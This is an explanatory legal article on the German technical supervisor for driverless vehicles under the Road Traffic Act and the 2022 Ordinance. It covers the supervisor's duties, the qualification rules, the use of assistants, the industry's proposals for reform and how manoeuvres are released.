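# Germany's technical supervisor for driverless vehicles: qualifications, staffing and decision authority

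## The law, the vehicle and the people it assigns

Under German law, the technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht) is the person who oversees a driverless motor vehicle on public roads. The supervisor can switch off the vehicle's driving function and approve or refuse manoeuvres that it cannot make without permission, such as crossing a solid line to get round a parked lorry, but does not steer or brake. Germany created the role in 2021, together with the rules that let driverless vehicles run in regular service inside approved areas.

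Two texts contain almost all the law on the role. Sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) cover vehicles with an autonomous driving function; the Act's current wording is in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), a federal ordinance usually shortened to AFGBV or the Ordinance, sets out the details on permits, staff and procedures.

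### Level 4 driving

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale drawn up by the standards organisation SAE International. At Level 3, a car can drive itself under certain conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need a driver as a fallback. It does all the driving within set limits, such as particular streets or weather, and must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if a problem arises. A Level 5 vehicle would do the same without those limits.

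German law makes nearly the same distinction, but in words instead of numbers. Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act cover "automated" driving functions, which need a driver. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take back control without delay. Under section 1a(4), anyone who activates the function and uses it counts as the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. Sections 1d onwards cover "autonomous" driving functions, for which there is no driver. The Act separates oversight from driving and assigns a technical supervisor instead.

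### The 2021 amendment and the 2022 Ordinance

Germany passed its rules for automated vehicles with a driver in June 2017. Companies could already test driverless vehicles on public roads before the later reform. A Bundestag paper on that reform describes the next step as moving from testing to regular operation, at first only in defined areas. The drafters thought national legislation was needed because there were no harmonised international rules.

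The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the amendment on 20 May 2021. The resulting act, dated 12 July 2021, added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act and came into force on 28 July 2021. Section 1j empowered the federal transport ministry to regulate many details, including the qualifications of the people involved and the exact requirements for releasing manoeuvres. The ministry used that power to issue the Ordinance on 24 June 2022, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. The Ordinance came into force on 1 July 2022.

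Regular operation has been slow to follow. German public transport has been running trials with self-driving buses for nine years, and two former showcase projects closed down in that time (Kellerhoff 2026, *9 Jahre Testmodus*). The Bundesrat now wants larger model regions to speed up the move into regular service. The distinction between testing and regular operation therefore still matters in practice. Under section 1i(1) of the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle on a testing permit (Erprobungsgenehmigung) must have a technical supervisor who is on site and monitors it permanently. The Act requires neither on-site presence nor permanent monitoring in regular operation.

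### The vehicle and its approvals

Section 1d(1) of the Road Traffic Act defines a vehicle with an autonomous driving function as one that can perform the driving task without a person driving, in a defined operating area, and that has the equipment prescribed by section 1e(2). Section 1e(2) lists ten abilities, the first of which is to drive within the operating area without a driver intervening and without the technical supervisor permanently monitoring the vehicle. The vehicle must also obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers, and its accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority without weighing one life against another by personal characteristics.

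Most of the other abilities concern the link to the supervisor. The vehicle must propose ways of continuing and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge them. It must report any impairment of its functions without delay, and signal early enough for the supervisor to make a decision when one is needed. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must detect this and not carry it out. The radio connection must be stable and protected against unauthorised access.

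Equipment alone does not put the vehicle on the road. Section 1e(1) also requires a technical approval, an approved operating area and ordinary registration.

The technical approval is normally the operating permit (Betriebserlaubnis), for which the manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA). Under section 3 of the Ordinance, the KBA examines the operating manual, the functional safety concept and the functional description, and brings in the Federal Office for Information Security to assess protection against attacks. The manufacturer must provide a vehicle free of charge so the KBA can check whether the documented security measures are in place.

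The operating area (Betriebsbereich) is the part of the public road network where the vehicle may drive itself. The company running the vehicle draws the area on a map and asks the competent authority to approve it. The federal state usually designates this authority, but for trunk roads under federal administration it is the federal infrastructure company. The authority must find, among other things, that the vehicle can handle the driving task in this area and that the roads meet the technical conditions in the operating permit.

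An application under section 8(1) of the Ordinance must include proof that a technical supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres at all times in the area, along with a declaration that the required staff and facilities exist. The operator must also notify the authority without delay when it adds or replaces staff. If the authority learns that nobody can reliably deactivate the vehicle or release manoeuvres any more, it must revoke the approval under section 10(1). An operator that loses its only qualified supervisor can therefore lose its approval for the whole area.

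### The minimal-risk state

Section 1d(4) of the Road Traffic Act defines the minimal-risk state (risikominimaler Zustand) as one in which the vehicle stops in the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights, with due regard to the traffic around it. The vehicle may enter this state on its own or when the supervisor prompts it. The Bundestag replaced the definition in the government's bill with this one when it passed the amendment, as the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) shows.

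The triggers are spread across section 1e(2). The vehicle must enter the minimal-risk state when

- it could continue only by breaking traffic law,
- a manoeuvre that the supervisor has specified would endanger people,
- it reaches a system limit or the edge of the operating area, or a fault impairs the driving function,
- the supervisor or a passenger deactivates the driving function,
- the radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to it.

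In each of these cases the vehicle stops itself, so avoiding a crash in the next two seconds does not depend on a person in a control room reacting in time. If the radio link fails, the vehicle stops. Whether a stopped vehicle is safe depends on where it stands, and the Ordinance has separate rules for getting it moving again or off the road.

### The keeper

In German traffic law, the keeper (Halter) is the person or company that runs a vehicle on its own account. For driverless vehicles, this will typically be a transport operator. The cost estimate in the government's 2021 bill is based on the assumption that private citizens will not be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

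Section 13 of the Ordinance makes the keeper responsible for an extended check every day before operation starts, including a test drive, and a full inspection every 90 days. The keeper must also provide suitable rooms and computer systems for the supervisor's work. Under section 1g of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must store operating data, including the number and times of released manoeuvres and the commands sent to the vehicle from outside, so there is a record of the supervisor's interventions.

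Section 1f(1) requires the keeper to ensure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. Keepers who meet the requirements may perform them themselves. Otherwise, they must appoint a suitable natural person under section 13(6) of the Ordinance.

### Who counts as the technical supervisor

Section 1d(3) of the Road Traffic Act defines the "Technische Aufsicht" as the natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and release manoeuvres for it. The name is slightly misleading because it literally means "technical supervision", which could also describe a department or a piece of software.

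The technical supervisor must be an identifiable natural person. A company can be the keeper, but it cannot be the technical supervisor, and neither can a control centre as such or an automatic system that approves manoeuvres. Section 1g(4) entitles the KBA to collect the supervisor's first and last name and proof of their qualifications. Section 14 of the Ordinance sets those qualifications, starting with a technical degree or a state technician's certificate, and also allows the supervisor to use assistants with the keeper's consent.

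The definition ties the technical supervisor to a particular vehicle while it is operating. An engineer who approved the software last year, or who will analyse the data next week, is not its technical supervisor. However, the definition sets no limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise.

The definition's deactivation requirement refers to section 1e(2) number 8, under which the supervisor must be able to switch off the driving function at any time. The vehicle then puts itself into the minimal-risk state rather than handing the steering to the supervisor. Passengers can also switch off the driving function, so this ability alone does not make someone a technical supervisor.

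The technical supervisor can release alternative manoeuvres, which passengers cannot do. An alternative manoeuvre is a way of continuing the journey that the vehicle may carry out only after the supervisor has released it. When the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it proposes the manoeuvre under section 1e(2) number 4. When something else prevents it from handling the situation on its own, section 1e(3) lets the supervisor specify the manoeuvre. In both cases the vehicle does the driving.

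The definition is based on what the person can do and does not require them to be watching the vehicle at any given moment. This is consistent with the first item on the equipment list, under which a vehicle that needs permanent monitoring does not qualify for regular operation.

### What the supervisor has to do

Section 1f(2) sets out the supervisor's duties under four numbers:

1. The supervisor must assess an alternative manoeuvre and release it once the vehicle has indicated it, provided that the data allow an assessment and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.
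2. The supervisor must deactivate the driving function without delay as soon as the vehicle system indicates that this is necessary.
3. The supervisor must evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own functional status and, where necessary, start measures to secure the traffic situation.
4. The supervisor must contact the passengers without delay when the vehicle enters the minimal-risk state, and start whatever measures road safety requires.

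All four duties begin with something that the vehicle reports or does. None of them requires the supervisor to watch the traffic on a screen and spot hazards that the vehicle has missed, as a driver would have to. The arrangement therefore relies heavily on the vehicle detecting its own limits. If it assesses a situation wrongly and sends no signal, these duties give the supervisor little reason to step in, despite the power to deactivate the vehicle at any time.

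This division also depends on the tasks of the other parties. The manufacturer, for instance, must make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the technical requirements and must offer training in the supervisor's tasks.

| Who | Main tasks | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Applies for the operating permit; assesses risks; proves protection against attacks and a secure radio link; writes the operating manual; offers training | Road Traffic Act, s. 1f(3); Ordinance, ss. 3 and 12 |
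| Keeper | Maintains and inspects the vehicle; defines the operating area and applies for its approval; appoints and equips the technical supervisor; stores data | Road Traffic Act, ss. 1f(1) and 1g; Ordinance, ss. 7, 8 and 13 |
| Technical supervisor | Assesses and releases manoeuvres; deactivates the driving function; evaluates status signals; contacts passengers | Road Traffic Act, s. 1f(2); Ordinance, s. 14 |
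| KBA | Issues operating permits and testing permits; carries out market surveillance | Road Traffic Act, ss. 1e(4) and 1i; Ordinance, ss. 3 to 6 and 16 |
| Authority for the operating area | Approves the area; checks the keeper's compliance; revokes the approval if its conditions lapse | Ordinance, ss. 7 to 10 |

### What the May 2026 act changed

The most recent changes come from an act of 12 May 2026, number 142 in that year's Federal Law Gazette. Most of it concerns other matters, such as digital driving licences and parking enforcement. Article 8 amends the Ordinance, and the adopted wording in the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) alters one section only, section 16 on testing permits. **Section 14, on the technical supervisor, is unchanged.**

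The act simplifies the description of test vehicles in section 16 and corrects the list of rules from which the KBA may exempt them. The list had run two items together, so it was unclear whether the KBA could include exemptions from the general vehicle construction rules in its decision. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026) attributes this to a drafting error and says the KBA should be able to make a single, bundled decision. The corrected list also covers the Ordinance itself, except for sections 15 and 16. That wording would let the KBA relax section 14 for a test vehicle, but not for one in regular operation.

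The same act made a larger change to the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e(1) now accepts an EU type-approval for fully automated vehicles, or a comparable approval, in place of the KBA's operating permit, according to the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The Bundesrat consented on 8 May 2026, and these changes take effect on the first day of the quarter after promulgation, probably 1 July 2026.

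Section 8(2) of the Ordinance still does not mention EU type-approval. It requires a keeper applying for an operating area to submit either a KBA operating permit or a foreign approval that the KBA has recognised as equivalent. The authorities will have to deal with that mismatch when the first type-approved vehicles arrive. These vehicles will still need a technical supervisor, because sections 1d and 1f of the Road Traffic Act apply to vehicles with an autonomous driving function whichever of these approvals they hold.

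## Who may serve as technical supervisor, and who may assist

The keeper of a driverless vehicle needs a technical supervisor who meets the requirements of section 14 of the Ordinance, whichever approval the vehicle holds. Under section 14(1), the supervisor must have a technical qualification, training by the vehicle's manufacturer and a driving licence for the vehicle's class, and must be reliable. Section 14(2) allows the supervisor to use assistants, who need practical experience instead of a technical qualification.

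### The technical qualification

In the consolidated text from the Bundesministerium der Justiz, section 14(1) number 1 accepts qualifications in five fields:

- mechanical engineering (Maschinenbau),
- vehicle engineering (Fahrzeugtechnik),
- electrical engineering (Elektrotechnik),
- aerospace engineering (Luft- und Raumfahrttechnik),
- aircraft engineering (Luftfahrzeugtechnik).

The qualification may be a bachelor's or master's degree, one of the older German engineering diplomas, or the certificate of a state-certified technician (staatlich geprüfter Techniker). The technician's certificate is vocational, so a supervisor does not need a university degree.

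The list of qualifications in section 14(1) is closed, with no clause for comparable ones, and it omits computer science and mechatronics. Somebody with a degree in automotive software would have to persuade the authority that the course counts as vehicle or electrical engineering. Work experience cannot replace a listed qualification, but it is not required either, so an engineer who meets the other conditions can take up the role straight after graduating.

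The federal transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr) gave its reasons in the draft *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), which went to the Bundesrat in February 2022. It wanted supervisors who fully understand the vehicle and its driving function as one complex system, can judge how operating that system affects safety in moving traffic, and can find and correct sources of danger and error in the driving function through technical analysis. The ministry acknowledged that these requirements go well beyond the suitability required for carrying passengers.

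The part about correcting errors is hard to reconcile with the supervisor's job, because none of the four duties under section 1f(2) of the Road Traffic Act involves repairing driving software. The Bundesrat's transport committee made a similar point in *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2022), the committee recommendations for the sitting on 20 May 2022. It argued that what a supervisor can do is limited even during a fault, because they are far from the vehicle and have no access to the driving function's programming. The committee concluded that not everyone who performs supervisory tasks needs the same high qualification. It used this argument to ease the rules for assistants but left the supervisor's own qualification unchanged.

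A supervisor has to decide what a warning about brakes, steering or sensors means for a vehicle with passengers on board, and a technical education probably helps. This is a more modest case for the requirement, but it would also support admitting some of the fields that the list leaves out.

### Manufacturer training and the driving licence

Section 14(1) number 2 requires the supervisor to have successfully completed training on the vehicle with its manufacturer. The training is specific to the vehicle, so a general course for control-room staff doesn't count, and someone who supervises shuttles from two manufacturers needs to train with both. Section 14(1) sets no minimum length or syllabus. The requirement to complete the training successfully suggests some kind of assessment, but the manufacturer can decide what form it takes. Manufacturers also have a commercial interest in their customers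 finding enough staff, so authorities have reason to check what the training contains.

Under number 3, the supervisor must hold a valid driving licence of the class that the vehicle would need. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr gave as examples class D1, the minibus licence, for a vehicle that carries up to 16 people, and class C1 for a goods vehicle of over 3,500 and up to 7,500 kilograms. For a car-sized robotaxi, an ordinary car licence is enough.

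The technical supervisor must hold a driving licence. The ministry accepted that the supervisor does not take over the driving, but it considered experience with vehicles of the same type essential to the supervisor's duties. The supervisor also needs to be able to drive because section 14(3) requires them to drive the vehicle manually after certain defects.

The licence requirement could hinder recruitment as much as the degree requirement. Presumably few engineers hold a minibus licence, so an operator of larger shuttles may have to pay for driving lessons before its new supervisor can start. But a candidate can get a missing licence within months, unlike a missing degree.

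### Reliability and the three-point limit

Section 14(1) number 4 requires the supervisor to be reliable (zuverlässig) with regard to their duties. To let the authority judge this, the keeper submits three documents with the application for the operating area:

- a criminal record certificate for official use (Führungszeugnis),
- an extract from the driving licence register (Fahrerlaubnisregister), which records the licences a person holds,
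- an extract from the driver fitness register (Fahreignungsregister), which records traffic offences and the penalty points for them.

Section 8(3) also lets the authority ask for further information. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a set of proposals from the German digital industry association, would remove both register extracts from the application. The KBA has direct access to the registers, so the association suggests that state authorities get the information from there. This would save the keeper some paperwork without changing the standard of reliability.

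The authority can use its judgement when a person has a criminal record, but section 14(1) sets a fixed limit for penalty points. A person with more than three points is not reliable.

The three-point limit came from the Bundesrat's committee on internal affairs. The ministry's draft had required the extract from the driver fitness register but set no maximum number of points. In the Bundesrat's recommendations, the committee compared the supervisor with an adult accompanying a newly licensed young driver. That adult may have no more than one point when applying. The committee settled on three for the supervisor because the licensing authorities send licence holders with four or five points a written warning and information about a voluntary driver fitness course.

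The committee also argued that without stricter requirements, there was no sufficient guarantee that supervisors could oversee a complex system and recognise faults and danger spots. Penalty points are weak evidence of that ability because they record offences a person committed as a driver, such as speeding, rather than how well the person reads a camera image or a fault message. The limit on points makes more sense as a test of whether a person respects traffic rules.

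Section 14(1) also has a drafting problem. It refers to points in the driving licence register, but points are recorded in the driver fitness register, so the limit, read literally, would never apply to anyone.

This is almost certainly a mistake. In its reasons, the committee begins with the extract from the driver fitness register and criticises the draft for not saying how many points are too many. The subsection already had one faulty reference. In the ministry's draft, the sentence on certificates pointed to a condition number 5, although the list ended at number 4, which suggests that an earlier version had a fifth condition. The committees corrected that reference in the same set of recommendations that introduced the wrong register.

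An authority will probably apply the limit as the committee intended. A rejected candidate could argue that a rule barring people from a job has to be clear, and that this one names the wrong register. Even if that argument succeeded, the authority would still have the right extract and could reject the candidate under the general reliability requirement. It would then have to explain why the candidate's offences matter for this job, instead of just counting points.

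### Appointment, staff changes and revocation

Under section 13(6) of the Ordinance, keepers must either meet the conditions of section 14 themselves or appoint someone who does. A company must always appoint someone. The ministry's draft mentioned only the duty to appoint, so it was unclear whether an individual who ran a vehicle and supervised it personally needed the qualifications. The Bundesrat's transport committee proposed the present wording to clarify this.

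Section 13(6) does not prescribe a form for the appointment or require the supervisor to be the keeper's employee. A small transport operator could presumably appoint an engineer who works for a specialist control-centre company. It would still have to ensure that the engineer is trained for its particular vehicle and has suitable rooms and equipment. For the equipment, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr expected monitors that show the vehicle's surroundings, a means of talking to passengers and other road users, unmistakable signals when the supervisor has to act, and input devices for carrying out the supervisor's decision.

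One technical supervisor will rarely be enough, because somebody has to be available whenever the vehicle operates. A service that runs from early morning until midnight needs cover for shifts, holidays and illness. The keeper can appoint several supervisors or rely on assistants.

The authority checks the staff when it approves the operating area. When the keeper later reports new or replacement staff under section 9(7), the rules on certificates apply again. Section 9(7) doesn't expressly require a new supervisor to wait for the authority's consent before starting work, although the authority can carry out checks at any time under section 9(6).

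If a supervisor with three points receives a fourth for speeding, the keeper may not know about it, even though the keeper must report later changes to the conditions for approval. The Ordinance requires no regular renewal of the register extracts, so the extra point could go unnoticed for years. A careful keeper would ask its supervisors to report new points, and the authority could impose a similar duty as a condition of the approval under section 9(5).

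If the authority learns that the staff no longer meet the requirements of sections 13 and 14, section 10(1) number 4 requires it to revoke the approval for the operating area. According to the ministry's reasons, the authority has no discretion in this decision. The condition that the authority must learn of the problem comes from the Bundesrat's transport committee, which wanted to make clear that authorities need not monitor operators continuously. The committee expected them to rely on tips from third parties.

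Section 10(4) allows the authority to suspend an approval temporarily, but only when the roads no longer meet the technical requirements, for example because of roadworks. No similar rule covers a temporary lack of staff. An authority would presumably give the keeper a chance to name a replacement before concluding that the conditions are no longer met. Once the authority has revoked the approval, the vehicle may not operate on public roads. If no approval for an operating area remains, section 11(7) requires the keeper to have the vehicle taken out of service without delay.

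### Assistants

Section 14(2) allows the supervisor, with the keeper's consent, to use "further suitable natural persons" to fulfil the supervisor's duties. These assistants need at least three years of professional experience in transport or motor vehicles. They must also train with the manufacturer at least once a year on handling the vehicle and on any significant changes to it or its driving function. Each course ends with a practical test in which the assistant must deal with simulated faults. The supervisor keeps a record of who has completed the training.

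An assistant who releases manoeuvres or drives the vehicle manually needs a valid licence for the vehicle's class. Other assistants don't need a licence.

The ministry's February 2022 draft was much stricter and required assistants to have the same qualifications as the people responsible for a vehicle's maintenance. They needed either a master craftsman's examination in motor mechanics, or an engineering degree or technician's certificate plus at least three years' work with motor vehicles.

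Two committees of the Bundesrat objected. The economic affairs committee called the requirements clearly too high and out of proportion to many of the tasks that a supervisor might delegate. It feared that projects with larger shuttle fleets would not find enough staff or would fail because of the cost. It also reported that most participants at a meeting between the states, the ministry and the KBA on 9 March 2022 saw no difficulty in giving some of the supervisor's tasks to skilled workers trained by the manufacturer.

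The transport committee was thinking of drivers and control-centre staff at public transport companies. It argued that, with thorough training, they could safely do the work under the guidance of a fully qualified supervisor. It added that engineers would be scarce because operators would be competing for them with the technical inspection services. The change would also, it said, give existing transport workers a new job prospect.

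The economic affairs committee would have accepted two years' experience and required no test, while the transport committee wanted three years, the test with simulated faults, and the licence. The current section 14(2) uses the transport committee's wording.

It also lets assistants do a wide range of tasks. Section 14(2) does not restrict which duties a supervisor may delegate, and the licence rule makes sense only if assistants may release manoeuvres. A former bus driver could therefore decide whether a shuttle may cross a solid line while the technical supervisor, an engineer, works elsewhere in the building.

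The Ordinance doesn't say whether the supervisor must be on duty at the same time as the assistants or only available by phone. The transport committee wrote of guidance by the supervisor, but section 14(2) doesn't use that word. The answer affects, among other things, how large a fleet one qualified person can support. The duties remain the supervisor's own, however, so a supervisor who can't be reached for a whole shift would have trouble showing that they are fulfilling them.

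| | Technical supervisor, s. 14(1) | Assistant, s. 14(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Degree or state technician's certificate in one of five fields | None specified |
| Work experience | None specified | At least three years in transport or motor vehicles |
| Manufacturer training | Required; no repetition spelled out | Required at least once a year |
| Practical test | None specified | Yes, including simulated faults |
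| Driving licence | Always, in the vehicle's class | Only for releasing manoeuvres or driving manually |
| Reliability | Three documents; no more than three points | Must be "suitable"; no separate documents or limit on points |
| Route into the role | The keeper appoints the person | The supervisor uses the person, with the keeper's consent |

The text expressly requires yearly retraining only for assistants, whom it calls the "natural persons deployed" (eingesetzte natürliche Personen). Section 14(1) describes the supervisor in similar words, but applying the training rule to supervisors doesn't fit the rest of the paragraph it appears in. The supervisor has to document the training of these persons, and they need a licence only for certain tasks, whereas a supervisor always needs one.

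A supervisor who trained in 2023 could still be overseeing a vehicle in 2028, after its software has changed several times. The assistants would have learned about each significant change, but section 14 would not have required the supervisor to attend any refresher course. A sensible keeper will send the supervisor to the training anyway, and an authority could probably require this as a condition of the approval.

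The difference in reliability checks may be unintended. Under the ministry's draft, assistants had to meet section 13(2), which requires proof of reliability. The transport committee replaced that reference with its own list, which omits this proof. The word "suitable" may still cover reliability, and the authority can ask for more information under section 8(3). But section 14(2) doesn't include the three-point limit, even though an assistant may release the same manoeuvres as a supervisor.

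### Five candidates

A computer science graduate who has spent five years developing driving software cannot be a technical supervisor, because computer science is not on the list. This exclusion fits poorly with the ministry's reasoning, since few people are better placed to find errors in a driving function. The graduate could become an assistant if the authority accepts the five years as professional experience in motor vehicles. That seems likely if the graduate worked for a car manufacturer, but less certain if the employer was a software supplier.

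A master car mechanic also cannot serve as technical supervisor, because section 14(1) does not accept the master's examination in place of an engineering degree. Section 13(2) treats the examination as equal to an engineering degree combined with three years' work with motor vehicles, but only for maintenance and inspection. The mechanic could take charge of the vehicle's 90-day inspections and, with three years' experience, also assist the technical supervisor.

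A bus dispatcher without a technical qualification is the sort of person the transport committee wanted to bring in as an assistant. Three years in a control centre should count as experience in transport. The dispatcher would need to complete the manufacturer's training and pass the practical test. Without a minibus licence, the dispatcher could talk to passengers and evaluate status signals for a D1 shuttle, but could not release a manoeuvre for it. Section 14(2) doesn't require a licence to switch off the driving function.

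An aerospace technician with four penalty points has a certificate in one of the listed fields, but eligibility as technical supervisor depends on how the mistaken reference to the driving licence register is read. Four points disqualify the technician on the intended reading but not on the literal one. A keeper would be unwise to base its staffing on the literal reading. The technician might still qualify as an assistant, since the points limit doesn't apply to assistants, but would need three years' experience in transport or motor vehicles. It is debatable whether work on aircraft counts as experience in transport.

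A mechanical engineer with only a car licence has the right degree to supervise a shuttle that carries 12 passengers, but can't be its technical supervisor without a class D1 licence. The engineer could already supervise a driverless car, given the manufacturer's training for it. In the meantime, the engineer could become an assistant only with three years' experience. A recent graduate with the right licence therefore qualifies as a supervisor but not as an assistant, which is odd because supervisors are meant to guide assistants.

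### Objections to the requirements

Bitkom, an association representing more than 2,300 companies, argues that a general academic degree is not enough to show that someone can interact safely with a particular driving system. It considers the required qualifications irrelevant and says they exclude capable people and burden manufacturers and keepers without measurably improving safety.

The example of the computer science graduate partly supports Bitkom's criticism. It is hard to see why a degree in aircraft engineering should prepare someone better for supervising a robotaxi than a degree in robotics. But Bitkom overstates its case when it says that section 14 requires formal degrees for operational support tasks, because assistants can do those tasks and section 14(2) doesn't require them to have a degree. For maintenance staff, Bitkom proposes relevant vocational training plus the manufacturer's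 course instead. It doesn't name a comparable minimum standard for supervisors, so it's unclear what would replace the degree.

The 2022 changes also dealt with much of the related concern about a shortage of staff. An operator no longer needs an engineer, technician or master craftsman at every desk, but it still needs at least one fully qualified supervisor, and probably several if the authority expects one to be on duty whenever vehicles are running. Neither the Bundesrat's committees nor Bitkom gave a figure for the shortage, and with so few vehicles in regular operation, there is little experience from which to estimate it.

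Arguably, a more serious gap is that section 14(1) does not require a test of attention or judgement. The job may involve long quiet periods followed by a request about an unfamiliar scene, and the supervisor must then quickly judge from camera images and data whether a manoeuvre is safe. Neither a degree in electrical engineering nor a clean driving record shows that a person can do this. The manufacturer may test this ability during training.

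The assistants' practical test comes closest to filling this gap, but strangely, the Ordinance requires it only of them. The transport committee probably added it to make up for the missing degree, assuming that engineers wouldn't need it. However, handling a simulated fault is a different skill from understanding its technical cause. Extending the test to supervisors would be a simple, inexpensive improvement, since manufacturers have to run it for assistants anyway. Experiments are needed to determine how much training helps people in a control room.

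### A company as technical supervisor

Bitkom's most far-reaching proposal is to let legal persons, such as companies, serve as technical supervisor alongside natural persons. Individuals would then perform the various duties in the company's name and on its behalf. Bitkom cites the United Kingdom's "no user in charge" operator as a model and would amend the Ordinance to match, including the keeper's duty of appointment in section 13(6).

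Bitkom mainly argues that supervision is already teamwork. In a control centre with dozens of vehicles, one employee might handle manoeuvre requests, another talk to passengers, and a third organise recovery. International industry standards also distinguish between assisting vehicles and assisting people, and Bitkom would like German law to follow them. Each task could then have its own qualification. The association believes that tying everything to one natural person is inefficient and slows fleet growth.

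Another advantage of having a company as supervisor is continuity. If the only qualified supervisor resigns, the keeper must find a replacement immediately. A company would remain the supervisor even if its employees changed, although it would still need suitable people on duty.

There are still good reasons to keep a named human being as supervisor. Three of the four conditions in section 14(1) concern personal qualities: education, a driving licence and reliability. A company has none of these in the relevant sense. If it became the supervisor, the law would have to specify which employees must meet the conditions. Bitkom promises clearly assigned operational roles but doesn't say whether every vehicle would have an identifiable, qualified person responsible for it at every moment.

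The change could also make the roles of supervisor and keeper less distinct. If a company that is the keeper could appoint itself technical supervisor, it would hold both sets of duties, and no particular person would have the standing to refuse a manoeuvre when the timetable is under pressure. A named supervisor may be the keeper's employee and face the same pressure, but they know that the decision is theirs and will be recorded as theirs. This protection is limited because section 14(2) already allows assistants to do much of the work.

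The present law already allows some of what Bitkom wants. Supervisors can divide tasks among assistants with different skills, and keepers can appoint more than one supervisor. Bitkom's stronger criticisms are of the list of degrees and the single standard for every kind of supervisory work. Parliament could address both and still require the supervisor to be a named person. If it does allow companies to serve as supervisors, a reasonable compromise would be to require them to name a qualified individual for each vehicle and shift.

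### The 2026 bill and the evaluation report

In October 2026, a government bill to cut bureaucracy in transport (21/8404) was before the Bundestag. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Regierung plant Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026) quotes the government as calling it the central package for tackling the backlog of reforms in this area of law. An earlier ministry draft with the same title, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), states its aims as removing unnecessary administrative burdens and speeding up infrastructure projects, especially on the railways.

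These general aims don't show whether the bill will affect the technical supervisor. Bitkom's plan to drop the register extracts would fit well in such a bill, but a proposal to let companies serve as supervisors would go beyond cutting paperwork. The consolidated Ordinance contains no amendment from the bill, so the present section 14 still applies.

The transport ministry has also evaluated the rules on autonomous driving, as section 1l of the Road Traffic Act requires. The press reported its findings in December 2026. *Verkehrsministerium sieht erhebliche Hürden für autonomes Fahren* (2026), a news item relaying a Politico report, describes the government's assessment as sobering. The evaluation may strengthen calls for reform, including of the supervisor's role, but it cannot change the law by itself.

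With the Bundesrat's consent, the ministry could amend the Ordinance to add computer science to the list in section 14(1), require yearly training for supervisors or correct the reference to the wrong register. But allowing a company to be the technical supervisor would require an act of parliament, because section 1d(3) of the Road Traffic Act defines the supervisor as a "natural person".

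## How the supervisor approves a manoeuvre

A driverless vehicle may reach a point where it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as the ban on crossing a solid line. It must then stop and wait for a decision from the technical supervisor, or from an assistant with the right driving licence. Under the Road Traffic Act, the request goes through five steps:

1. The vehicle detects that it has no lawful way of continuing and puts itself into the minimal-risk state (section 1e(2) number 3).
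2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data about the situation (section 1e(2) number 4).
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and either releases it or declines (section 1f(2) number 1).
4. The vehicle checks the manoeuvre again and does not carry it out if it would endanger people (section 1e(2) number 5).
5. If the check finds no danger, the vehicle drives the manoeuvre itself.

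The vehicle may break the rule only if the supervisor releases the manoeuvre and the manoeuvre passes the vehicle's final check, which the supervisor cannot override.

### Rule-breaking and "other impairments"

Section 1e(2) number 3 applies only if the vehicle has no lawful way forward. If it can turn into a side street and take another permitted route, it doesn't need a release. The Act sets no waiting time after which a road counts as blocked. A car in front may be queuing at a traffic light, dropping off a passenger or broken down, and the manufacturer has to program the vehicle to tell these cases apart. The supervisor will receive requests about ordinary queues if the vehicle asks too soon, and passengers will be stuck behind parked lorries if it waits too long.

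Section 1e(3) covers "other impairments" (sonstige Beeinträchtigungen) that prevent the vehicle from handling the driving task on its own. It is worded as a concession to manufacturers. A vehicle that cannot meet numbers 1 to 4 of section 1e(2) in such a situation still satisfies the Act if

- the supervisor can specify an alternative manoeuvre,
- the vehicle carries out that manoeuvre itself,
- the vehicle can prompt the supervisor to specify one in good time.

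Under section 1e(3), the supervisor doesn't have to choose from a list of proposals. The German text uses *vorschlagen* (propose) for the vehicle in section 1e(2) number 4 and *vorgeben* (specify) for the supervisor in section 1e(3). The supervisor might tell the vehicle to drive to a particular lay-by, and the vehicle would work out the path and speed.

In the reasons for its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government (Bundesregierung) expected other impairments to arise mostly when the vehicle is already standing safely but cannot decide whether a particular manoeuvre is permissible. Examples are a traffic light stuck on red, or a vehicle that has stopped on the hard shoulder and could drive slowly to the nearest lay-by, where passengers can get out. The category excludes sudden disturbances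 while driving, because the vehicle must handle those without help.

These examples make it unclear which of the two provisions applies. Driving through a red light looks like a breach of traffic law, which would put it under section 1e(2) number 3. The federal government used an obstacle beside a solid line to explain section 1e(3), although that is the most obvious case for number 3. It also wanted the vehicle to propose at least one manoeuvre in these situations, with the supervisor able to specify another where possible. The wording of section 1e(3) does not set this order of preference.

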